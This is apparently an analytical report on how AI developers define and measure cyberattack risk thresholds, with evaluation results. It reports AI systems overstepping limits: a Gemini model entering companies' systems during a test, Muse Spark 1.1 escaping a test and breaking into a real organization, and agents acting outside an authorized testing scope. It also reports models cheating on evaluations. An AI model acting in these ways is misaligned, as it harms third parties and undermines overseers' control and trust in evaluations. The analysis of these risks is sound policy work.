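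Outsiders have few ways to check Anthropic's judgment. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that could greatly speed up research, which for now means AI research. Strong hacking ability alone doesn't trigger this requirement. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a review of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right. Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report.

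ARI, a US group that campaigns on AI policy, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Even a diligent attorney general would struggle to check the cyber tiers, because deciding whether Mythos 5 belonged in Tier 1 requires access to the model without its safeguards.

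Anthropic gave outside testers access to Mythos Preview and published their unfavourable results along with the impressive ones. Epoch AI could review the public evidence partly because there was so much of it. But this openness was mostly voluntary. Anthropic acknowledged in April that its assessments of its models' capabilities rely increasingly on "subjective judgments", because many of its tests have become too easy for the models.

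Anthropic now wants governments to make some of this compulsory. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring large developers to test their most advanced models, publish the findings and submit the models to independent evaluation. The proposal lists four catastrophic risks that the rules should address, including cyber risk.

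## Google DeepMind: uplift measured as additional expected harm

Google DeepMind has included a cyber threshold in every version of its safety policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, since 2024. The current threshold, in version 3.1 (2026), applies to a model that gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". This describes the danger better than a list of hacking skills does, but it is much harder to test, because someone has to predict how many attacks criminals will attempt, how many will succeed and how much damage each will do.

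### From described abilities to expected harm

The company calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". To set one, it identifies the main ways in which a model without safeguards could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum capabilities the model would need. Its wording for help with cyberattacks has changed twice:

| Version | Date | The model reaches the critical level if it... |
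|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2024 | enables an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting national infrastructure |
| 2.0 | February 2025 | significantly assists high-impact attacks and cuts their overall cost by a factor of ten or more |
| 3.0 | September 2025 | gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | (same wording as 3.0) |

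The first edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defined its cyber levels by what a model could do. One level covered models that help amateurs carry out attacks, and another covered models that fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organizations. Evaluators could test for both on replica networks, but the amateur level did not account for what a skilled group could do with the same model.

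Version 2.0, archived by AGORA as *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), instead measured how much work a model saved attackers. A model that cut the work behind a major attack from ten months to one reached the threshold, whether the attackers were beginners or experts. This is the only version that put a number on help with attacks. But reducing the work doesn't necessarily increase the damage. A gang that already has more stolen passwords than it can use may not attack anyone new just because break-ins take less work.

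Version 3.0 based the threshold on extra damage. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that deserve the strictest treatment. The new wording focuses better on what matters, since a tenfold saving that leads to no extra damage no longer counts, but it is a less precise test because it no longer includes a number. It also drops the separate level for automated attacks, so automation matters only if it adds to the harm.

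Version 3.1 did not change the cyber wording. According to an outside summary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the two main changes were stronger protection against theft of the models and new, lower thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels. These cover "significant but not severe" harm from weapons of mass destruction and from models that might escape human control. None covers cyberattacks, so a model that adds significant but not severe harm through them crosses neither kind of threshold.

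### "Additional", "severe" and "high impact"

A footnote explains that "additional" means "relative to a baseline without generative AI". Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has the same footnote. Because this baseline is fixed, small improvements are counted together, even if each would be too small to matter alone.

This comparison is stricter than Anthropic's, which is between Fable 5 and the company's own Opus 4.8. OpenAI's cyber levels have no baseline date. The drawback of Google DeepMind's choice is that nobody can observe a 2026 without generative AI. Crime figures from before chatbots became common are the nearest substitute, but companies have since changed their software and defenses.

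The cyber threshold gives no figure for "severe" harm, in deaths or money. The framework establishes only that severe harm is worse than significant harm.

The cyber threshold also doesn't specify an attacker or scenarios, whereas the equivalent level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to "low to medium resourced actors" in "reference scenarios". The cyber threshold therefore includes help to expert and state-backed groups, which is an advantage over policies that consider only novices. But without agreed scenarios, careful evaluators could imagine different attacks and reach different results.

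The phrase "high impact" restricts the threshold further. The more natural reading excludes the ten thousand small attacks, since a $200,000 theft is hardly high-impact. But expected harm is a sum, and these attacks add up to $2 billion, so by that measure they should count. Google DeepMind could argue that their combined impact is high.

### The definition as a calculation

If all the attacks are alike, the threshold depends on this difference:

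additional expected harm = (attempts × chance of success × damage per success, with the model) − (the same product, without it)

The framework contains no such formula, but this is the ordinary meaning of expected harm. Suppose that without the model, criminals would make 40 serious attempts a year, each with a 10 percent chance of causing $300 million in damage. The table compares this with three invented futures in which they have the model:

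| | Attempts | Chance of success | Expected harm | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 40 | 10% | $1.2 billion | – |
| Only attackers use it | 60 | 15% | $2.7 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Defenders use it too | 60 | 8% | $1.44 billion | $0.24 billion |
| Defenders use it very well | 60 | 6% | $1.08 billion | −$0.12 billion |

If only attackers use the model, the extra attempts alone would add $0.6 billion in expected harm, and the higher success rate alone would add the same amount. Combining the two adds a further $0.3 billion. With 60 attempts, the added harm falls to zero at a success rate of about 6.7 percent. A difference of two percentage points in the success rate, which no laboratory could reliably predict, changes the result by $360 million.

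Whether $1.5 billion is "severe" is unclear. It exceeds the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53, although that law requires the damage to come from a single incident. It is less than 1 percent of the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

It is also unclear whether the total harm or each event has to be severe. Nine successful attacks a year instead of four, at $300 million each, would add $1.5 billion of expected harm, as would an extra 1 percent chance of a $150 billion disaster. The extra attacks might be enough if the total has to be severe, but if each event has to be, they might not count, while the added chance of disaster would.

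In practice, Google DeepMind still measures something closer to the old threshold. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company says it studied several examples of high-impact attacks and asked experts to estimate the cost of each step. It then considered how much advances in AI could reduce those costs, drawing on its own research into attackers' bottlenecks.

This is a sensible way to begin, but estimating harm from cost requires a large further assumption about how many more attacks people will attempt. Suppose tests show that a model makes an attack ten times cheaper, with the same 10 percent chance of success. If attempts rise from 40 to 60, expected harm increases by $0.6 billion, but if they rise to 400, it increases by $10.8 billion. The same test result is compatible with both figures because the added harm depends on how many people want to commit the crime and can get paid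 for it.

### Do the defenders' gains count?

On one reading of the footnote, the break-ins that the model helps prevent count too, because defenders wouldn't have the model in a world without generative AI. A full comparison of the two worlds would therefore measure net harm, which is only $0.24 billion when defenders also use the model.

Judging by the rest of the wording, the threshold probably means gross harm, which is the harm that the model's help to attackers would add if defenders stayed as they are. The threshold refers to uplift "with high impact cyber attacks", and the framework describes misuse as "threat actors" using a model's capabilities to cause harm. In the example, the added gross harm is $1.5 billion however well the defenders do.

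The cyber part of the framework mentions defense only where it explains how well developers should protect a model from theft. Google DeepMind reasons that if a model were stolen, "automated cyber-defense and social adaptation" could limit the damage, so very expensive security is probably not worthwhile. This seems optimistic, because a thief can remove the safeguards and start attacking at once, while a hospital may need months to replace old software. It is also odd that the framework treats defenders' gains as a reason for less protection against theft but does not explicitly count them when the company decides whether to release a model.

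Gross harm is still the better trigger for safeguards, because even a model that reduces losses overall can need them. Suppose defenders use the model so well that it saves $0.12 billion on net, leaving losses of $1.08 billion. If safeguards kept attackers to their original 40 attempts while defenders still held the success rate to 6 percent, losses would fall to $0.72 billion.

Net harm matters more for the decision to withhold a model from everyone. In the example, withholding it leaves losses at $1.2 billion, which is higher than if it were released with or without safeguards. If only attackers would use the model effectively, withholding it is better than releasing it without safeguards. A company that looks only at gross harm can't tell these two situations apart.

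However, a net figure can hide who is harmed. In the patching program, a bank that installs fixes within hours might gain from the model, while a hospital that updates once a year loses. Subtracting the hospital's loss from the bank's gain may still give a reassuring total.

### Early warning evaluations and alert thresholds

Since nobody can measure expected harm before release, Google DeepMind tests capabilities and then makes a judgment. Its "early warning evaluations" measure how close a model is to a critical level. They test the model against specific threats, using the additional software and computing power that somebody might later combine with it.

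The company also sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level. A model that crosses it could reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The alert threshold works much like the yellow line that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI put before each red line.

Google DeepMind does a full assessment before the first outside release of a new model. A later version needs another one only if it is materially more capable and the company believes the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. The company may also skip the assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers, if its internal reviewers find the remaining risk acceptable.

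When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google DeepMind examines how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response plan. Under version 3.0 of its framework, the plan for a model still "quite distant" from that level might include more testing. Under version 3.1, the plan may include moving the alert threshold, provided that the risks remain acceptable. Moving it can be reasonable, because tests become too easy and a threshold that every new model crosses is useless as a warning. But if the company can move a threshold after a model crosses it, outsiders need to see the old and new thresholds to know whether the model was safe or the company had become more tolerant of risk, and the framework doesn't promise to publish them.

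Google DeepMind can release a model that reaches the critical level. Before a general release, it must write a safety case arguing that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and its internal reviewers must agree. It must also protect the model adequately against theft. The framework explicitly allows further development and internal use without the safeguards against misuse, whereas OpenAI promises to halt development at its Critical level.

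This makes the cyber level poorly suited to the unsupervised agent, which may escape during an internal test. The framework covers such agents under misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with what the developer wants. A Tracked Capability Level for misalignment applies if Google DeepMind can't rule out a model "significantly undermining human control", and the company must then assess internal uses as well. The Gemini model that entered three companies' systems during a test raises this kind of concern.

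### What the Gemini reports found

Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, both reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a record of Google's disclosure, notes that the newer model had stronger cyber capabilities and that safeguards remained in place. It would be useful for people outside Google to know how much closer the newer model came to the critical level, but the threshold results are the same for both models and don't show this.

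The models that followed in October 2026 were much more prominent as hacking tools. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the Argon model against the cyber critical level and includes independent external testing. It assesses the model's abilities separately from its safeguards, which it tests for resistance to jailbreaks. It is right to separate them because a critical level describes what a model could do without safeguards, while the decision to release it depends on what attackers could get the model to do despite them.

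Google first gave Argon to selected defenders through its Fairwind Program, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Google says the model found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use around the world.

*Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 88.2 percent on SEC-bench Pro, a test of skill with software vulnerabilities. Google also released this model first to vetted defenders. The restricted release doesn't establish that Carbon reached the critical level, because Google can be stricter than its framework requires. The score doesn't establish it either, because the benchmark doesn't measure how many more attacks would succeed or how much harm they would cause.

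Less than two weeks later, Google opened Carbon to paying developers and businesses, according to *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026). This gave defenders only a short head start. In the formula, early access lowers attackers' chance of success only to the extent that defenders act on what they find.

Google DeepMind also used agents built on Carbon to prove security guarantees for libsignal, the code library behind the Signal messaging app. Such proofs avoid the main problem with the patching program because they don't point attackers to flaws. As long as a proof's assumptions hold, it rules out attacks that depend on breaking the proven property. An assessment of gross harm would not count this benefit.

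### When a rival's model is just as dangerous

Google DeepMind uses a different baseline once a model has reached the critical level. When deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

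Google therefore uses a baseline without generative AI to judge whether a model is dangerous, but it also considers a baseline that includes rivals' models when deciding whether to release it. Suppose a competitor's model has already raised expected losses from $1.2 billion to $2.7 billion, and Google's new model would help attackers just as much. Google's model would add $1.5 billion in expected losses compared with a world without generative AI, but it may add almost nothing when the competitor's model is already available.

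The second figure is also relevant, but if three companies have equally capable models, each can point to the other two and conclude that its own model adds no harm. By that reasoning, no company is responsible for the $1.5 billion, even though attackers would lose their advantage if all three improved their safeguards. Google DeepMind acknowledges a version of this problem, writing that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

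A second model of equal skill can also help attackers. Suppose each of two models can write a working exploit for 60 of 100 targets. If their failures are unrelated, a gang that uses both can attack about 84. The second model adds nothing only if both fail on exactly the same targets. Their failures probably overlap a good deal, so the true figure would be between 60 and 84. Google could test this by trying its model on the targets that its rivals' models can't break into.

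The clause has some limits. Rival models are only one factor, along with how well Google's own safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. In the framework's more detailed example, the rival's safeguards are less effective than Google's, so the argument wouldn't obviously excuse Google if its own safeguards were the weakest. Version 3.1 also tightened the surrounding text by removing the words "for example", which had presented the conditions for accepting a model's risk as examples in version 3.0.

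Similar reasoning applies to theft. Google DeepMind may recommend less security for a model if other public models have much the same capabilities and weaker protection, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the model's weights outweigh the risks. Those benefits could include benefits to defenders.

Google DeepMind's framework does not require the company to announce that a competitor's poor safeguards helped to justify a release, so the public might never learn of it. OpenAI must make an announcement when it relies on its comparable clause.

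## Meta: thresholds written as outcomes, compared with Amazon and Microsoft

Google DeepMind considers rival models only when it decides whether to release a model it already regards as dangerous. Under Meta's first safety policy, from February 2025, rival models could matter earlier, when Meta judged how dangerous its own model was. A model reached the policy's highest level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which is hard to show when another company's model can do the same. In April 2026 Meta replaced that phrase in most places and rewrote the three cyber outcomes it wants to prevent.

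### Working backward from an outcome

Meta first names a catastrophic outcome, such as the takeover of a company's network, and then writes threat scenarios that lead to it. In one, attackers get into the network, find the valuable data, move from machine to machine and demand a ransom. For each scenario, Meta lists the "enabling capabilities" a model would need. Under the first policy, evaluators checked whether a model had all of these capabilities and was good enough at each. If so, they investigated whether the model could uniquely enable the scenario, according to Wccftech's *Meta Frontier AI Framework Mentions The Development Of Highly Risky AI Models*.

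The current policy, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, defends this method on the ground that outcomes are "more stable and enduring" than capabilities. That is true of blackouts and bank thefts, which will be just as unwelcome in ten years. Even so, Meta reworded all three cyber outcomes after 14 months:

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1 | Automated takeover, from start to finish, of a company-sized network that follows best security practice | A substantially easier or cheaper cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
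| Cyber 2 | Automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them | Automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software, causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| Cyber 3 | Widespread economic damage from long-running fraud and scams on a large scale | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss from long-running fraud, extortion and scams on a large scale |

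A forum post about the first policy, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, complained that the cyber outcomes seemed "very high". This was right for Cyber 1. The extortion group directs its own attack, and a power operator has rarely installed every patch. Either fact would have put the group's $600 million blackout outside the 2025 wording. The new scenario requires only that the target have security "typical for that class of environment" and that the model contribute substantially to the break-in. The extortion group now fits if $600 million is "significant", but Meta gives no figure for that word.

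The new wording also distinguishes the group from an authorized tester, at least in principle. A security firm that takes over a hospital's network with permission causes no casualties or large losses, so the new wording doesn't describe its work. The 2025 wording described only the takeover. Evaluators still have to measure the same skill in both cases.

Cyber 3 is the most unusual of the three because it covers fraud, for which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no cyber threshold. Meta would count the many small attacks if they were scams, since ten thousand losses of $200,000 are surely widespread economic damage.

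### The race in Cyber 2

The 2025 version of Cyber 2 made defenders' speed part of the definition. Suppose a model lets attackers find a flaw on day 20 and finish a working exploit on day 25. The software vendor finds the same flaw on day 10 but needs 30 days to fix it, so the exploit is ready 15 days before the patch. If the vendor needed only 10 days, the patch would come out on day 20, five days before the exploit. The same model therefore leads to the outcome only for the slower vendor's customers.

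This approach has some merit, because the danger of a flaw-finding model depends on whether the flaws are fixed before attackers exploit them. But a laboratory can't measure how quickly thousands of vendors will respond, and the answer might change between the test and the release.

The wording of Cyber 2 also sets the cutoff too early for the patching program. A flaw is no longer a zero-day once the vendor has published a fix, so Cyber 2 doesn't cover attacks on customers who haven't installed it.

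In 2026 Meta removed the race between attackers and defenders from its scenario. In the new scenario, a model finds and exploits flaws that would take human expert teams a month or more to find, on average, and does so for much less money or time. Evaluators can at least ask experts how long a search would take. Meta now separately promises to "rigorously study" how any model that reaches the cyber threshold affects attackers and defenders, and to consider giving defenders access on different terms. That study is a better place to consider defenders than the threshold itself, although Meta doesn't explain how the study would change a model's rating.

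### Three levels, and what they require

Meta rates a model before adding safeguards. In its first policy, a model was Critical if it would uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Meta had to stop developing such a model. A model that gave significant uplift was High, and Meta had to reduce the risk before releasing it. Meta could release a Moderate model.

Now a model is High if its release could "substantially contribute" to a scenario. Meta defines this as being "a material factor" in the outcome. Meta may release a High model once safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". A model is Critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a scenario, or if its release could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate that risk in the planned release. Meta may continue developing a Critical model only with safeguards that reduce the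 risk to the same level.

Meta made the levels easier to reach and softened the instruction for the highest level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". If no safeguard works, Meta would still have to stop or choose a more limited release.

The rating also depends on how Meta plans to release the model. If the model runs only inside Meta's own apps, Meta tests against people who try to trick the model with prompts. If Meta publishes the weights, it must also consider people who retrain the model, since they can remove its refusals. The same model could therefore be safe enough to offer as a chatbot but too dangerous to publish.

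### Why "uniquely" is a problem

Two companies could each build a model that can take over a well-protected bank's network. If the first company releases its model in March, that model plainly enables something new. If the second releases its model in April, when criminals already have the first, it can argue that its model does not uniquely enable anything. The second model might still be High under Meta's 2025 policy, but the company could dispute that too by measuring uplift against the March model. The second model would then cross no threshold, even though it is as dangerous as the first.

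Meta's 2026 definition of "uniquely enabling" clarifies the term a little by describing a model that is "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome. On one reading, a model can meet this definition even if a rival model could have replaced it, just as a getaway driver can be essential to a robbery even if another driver was available. A company lawyer could reply that a replaceable model is not essential.

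The replacement test, "substantially contribute", avoids most of this, but the counterfactual baseline is still ambiguous. All three cyber scenarios compare a model's help with what is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". This could mean a world without advanced AI, or, read literally, a world without only Meta's own new models, because Meta defines "Frontier AI" as a model "that we are developing for deployment". Meta probably didn't intend the literal reading. But it also describes uplift studies in which the comparison group may use "existing AI models", and such a study would measure Meta's model against its rivals.

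### The Muse models

Meta published the new policy together with its report on Muse Spark, the first model in a new family. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model could get into some systems but could not complete a full attack scenario.

The next version was harder to classify. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), from July, concludes that Meta could not rule out a High rating for cybersecurity before safeguards. Meta reached this in two stages:

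1. *Simple challenges.* A model stays at "moderate or lower" if it solves fewer than 75 percent of the challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 97 percent of Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had also nearly exhausted. At this point Meta treats a model as High and holds back the release until it has done harder tests.
2. *Realistic challenges.* For Cyber 1, one example of a High result is finishing an attack on a corporate-scale network in any of ten attempts without setting off standard alarms. For Cyber 2, it is a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software.

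Muse Spark 1.1 completed one of ten network scenarios, succeeding in one of 20 attempts. It got a foothold in six, up from three for its predecessor. On ExploitGym, a test in which the model is given a known flaw and must write an exploit for it, it solved 5 of 869 tasks with two hours for each, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 216. The companies used different setups, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

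Meta could have argued under the old test that a model so far behind its rivals did not uniquely enable anything, but under the new test it erred on the side of caution. Meta's cut-off is inconsistent, because Meta calls for "reliable and consistent success" and then gives an example that one success in ten attempts would satisfy. The looser standard is probably right for criminals who can keep trying, though each failure gives defenders another chance to notice them.

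Meta's evidence on fraud is much weaker. In its test for Cyber 3, the model tries to persuade a skeptical simulated victim to do something like click a link. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 5.1 out of 100, against 13.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the test doesn't cover the policy's examples of dangerous fraud capabilities, which are running tens of thousands of fake accounts and laundering money. Meta concedes that persuasion isn't what most directly limits the scale of fraud today.

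Meta rated the risk remaining after safeguards "moderate or lower" and released the model. Jailbreaks against it succeeded on 2.8 percent of one set of harmful cyber requests, compared with 31.6 percent or more for three rival models. The tradeoff was that it wrongly refused 5.7 percent of harmless requests in the matching test, compared with 1.3 percent for GPT-5.5, so the hospital's testers would run into more refusals with Meta's model. Meta plans to offer riskier dual-use help to "qualified and trusted customers".

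Less than a month later, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a hacking test and broken into a real organization. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that this raised "fundamental questions" about Meta's containment. The incident closely resembles the case of the unsupervised agent, and Meta's cyber outcomes don't describe it well unless the victim suffered a large loss. The policy has a separate category for loss of control, in which Meta had rated the model "moderate or lower". But it lists containment failures only among risks that need more research, so a model can break into another organization's servers without crossing any of Meta's thresholds.

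Muse Wonder followed in October. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta again judged the remaining risk, including cyber risk, to be moderate or lower with protections in place.

### Amazon's attacker and Microsoft's ladder

In the Frontier Model Forum's table from January 2026, Amazon's and Microsoft's thresholds both begin with the attacker, but they differ in who that attacker is.

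Amazon has a single cyber threshold. A model meets it if it enables a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an "undergraduate level understanding" of hacking, to both discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate the work of exploiting them. A model that only helps with known flaws stays below the threshold, however many people it helps. So does one that finds new flaws but leaves users to exploit them. The threshold doesn't require damage, so it covers authorized testing as much as extortion. But a trial with computer science students could come reasonably close to measuring whether a model meets it.

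Microsoft has four levels, which depend on both the attacker's skill and the seriousness of the attack:

- *Low.* The model helps people gather public information about security threats but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack.
- *Medium.* It helps a low-skilled person with simple phishing or similar deception, by partly automating tasks such as choosing targets, but not the execution.
- *High.* It gives a person of low to medium skill meaningful uplift with highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for example by finding chains of zero-days.
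- *Critical.* It gives a low-skilled person meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or it lets a well-funded expert carry out new and effective strategies against hardened targets.

Microsoft rightly includes experts, whom Amazon's threshold leaves out, but its levels don't separate cases clearly. A model that helps a beginner find a chain of zero-days seems to meet both High and Critical. One that helps beginners carry out many ordinary break-ins at small businesses falls into a gap in the middle, because it does more than Medium describes but none of the attacks is "highly disruptive".

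### One model under three policies

A hypothetical model searches popular web server software for flaws. Someone who has taken an undergraduate course in hacking sets it up, and within a week it finds a critical zero-day and writes a reliable exploit. An expert team would have needed six weeks. The model is no use to complete beginners, and it can't take over a whole network.

If no other model can do this, the three policies roughly agree that it is dangerous. Small changes to the facts pull them apart:

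| | Meta (2026) | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model as described | High | Over the threshold | High |
| A free rival model does the same | Probably still High | Probably under | Probably still High |
| Only experts can set it up | High | Under | Critical, if the attack is a new strategy against a hardened target |
| It runs investment scams instead | High, if it removes a main obstacle to large-scale fraud | Under | At least Medium |

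The free rival model matters most under Amazon's threshold, because a model anyone can download is a publicly available tool in the ordinary sense of the term. Microsoft's levels don't name a baseline, so the rival may or may not count when judging "meaningful uplift". Under Meta's 2025 wording, the rival might have kept the model out of Critical.

Fewer people can misuse the version that only experts can set up. Amazon's threshold no longer applies to it, but Microsoft could rate it a level higher. Both results are understandable, because a tool for a few hundred experts may cause less crime than one for a hundred thousand students, but those experts are the people most able to shut down a power grid. Meta's zero-day scenario doesn't specify the attacker's skill, so Meta's rating stays the same, provided that the flaw could plausibly lead to large losses.

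## How uplift and expected harm are measured

Whether that hypothetical model crosses a threshold depends on how much more often criminals would succeed with its help, or how much their victims would lose. Evaluators can watch a model find a flaw and write an exploit, but they have to infer these future effects from tests, experiments, expert estimates and the little they know about real attackers.

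### Hacking challenges

The cheapest tests to run are capture-the-flag exercises and similar challenges. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4 percent of the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 each passed about half, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

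AISI also converts results into a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The time horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Newer models then exceeded the faster trend too. The EU's code calls for developers to forecast when their models will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far, and a forecast made in November would have been badly out of date by spring.

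Scores also depend on the test conditions. AISI found that models do better when they can use more computing power, so a low score may reflect a tight limit on it. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is, although a model that breaks the rules to get an answer is worrying for another reason, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

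A challenge also tells the model what to attack. Calcalist reported on a study in which AI agents did far worse when they had a broad environment and no particular target. Each successful break-in cost two to two and a half times as much. Agents spread their efforts too thinly or kept trying variations of a method that had already failed. A criminal who knows where to look could make up for much of this weakness, so the result matters more for autonomous attacks than for uplift.

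### Simulated networks

Simulated networks test whether a model can combine these skills. AISI's main simulation is of a company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of its first ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

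AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which succeeded in six of ten attempts. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. A developer that had relied on the first test to rule out attacks on industrial equipment would soon have been wrong, without anyone releasing a new model.

Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a model succeeds three times in ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent. This is a problem for Meta's rule of thumb, under which one success in ten attempts at a corporate-scale network can indicate that a model should be rated High. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so its rating would depend partly on luck.

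The biggest gap is that nobody defends the test networks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) pointed out that AISI's environments had no active defenders, no alerts, and none of the software companies use to detect and respond to intruders on their machines. A model can therefore act in ways that would get it detected and removed from a real network.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers on simulated networks, first with no active defenders and then with AI agents defending them. The attackers' success rate ranged from 41 to 100 percent in the undefended networks and from 0 to 55 percent in the defended ones. In one military scenario, the defending agent kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In a business scenario, the attacker still broke in, but the defending agent tripled the time this took and reduced the number of captured machines by 45 percent.

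A test without defenders is still useful for ruling out danger. If a model can't take over an undefended network even with a generous budget, it probably can't take over a defended one. But the best models now succeed at this test, so it can't show whether they would also succeed against a company that actively defends its network.

### Trials with people

AISI commissioned the research organization RAND to measure uplift in a controlled trial. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which gave 157 people three chains of hacking tasks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI.

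On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. But the differences in completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions, which suggests that AI helped them get started more than it helped them finish.

This result doesn't prove that the models were safe. Almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without AI, and when both groups score near zero, a trial can't detect help that falls just short of success. Half of the participants with AI also had requests refused, so the trial measured the models with their safeguards on, whereas Google DeepMind's critical level and Meta's initial rating are about models without them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers often test hacking skills both before and after adding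 safeguards, and uplift trials should make the same distinction.

The result was also soon out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands by itself, solved all the same challenges using models available in April 2026. Each took under an hour, and together they cost less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts without meaningful hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck. The paper appeared four weeks after the trial. A regulator who had relied on the trial would have concluded that novices gained little, just as anyone who could install the software became able to complete the tasks.

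No novices took part, so this was not a second trial. But if an agent does all the work, the novice's skill hardly matters, so a new trial would probably find uplift. The challenges would then be too easy to show which agent helped more, because nearly everyone with an agent would finish them.

A Chinese trial with more open-ended work found a much larger effect. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by penetration-testing experience. One randomly chosen person in each pair got Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to test an identical network, most of which was not directly reachable from outside.

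| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Valid security findings per person | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| People who found problems in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| People who tested systems outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Total actions outside the scope | 505 | 8 |

The person with AI made more findings in 18 of the 20 pairs, although the highest scorer worked without it. The same model working alone made 22 findings but never got into the internal network. Testing only the model would therefore have missed much of the uplift, because people working with the model got further than it did alone.

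This trial is close to the case of the authorized tester, and the last two rows of the table show a problem for definitions based on authorization. Even when a hospital has signed a contract for testing, the testers' model may do things the contract doesn't authorize. Participants in the trial had permission to test part of a network, and most of those with AI went beyond it. Four people accounted for 87 percent of the forbidden actions, but exceeding the permitted scope was common among the others too. In a survey that Yu and colleagues also ran, 43 percent of the practitioners who mostly delegate whole goals to a model named straying outside the scope or safety limits as a frequent problem.

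Hacking competitions provide larger samples but weaker comparisons. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a competition in which 73 percent of 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46 percent of 958 human teams. The teams chose whether to use AI, so the AI teams may have been more motivated or skilled to begin with. According to Hack The Box, which hosted the event, the AI teams' advantage was 3.89 times on medium-difficulty tasks, but only 1.69 times among the top 5 percent of teams. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows a single novice using an AI hacking tool for almost a year and compares the results with those of 29 earlier competitors. This can show how a beginner learns with such a tool, but one person can't represent criminals in general.

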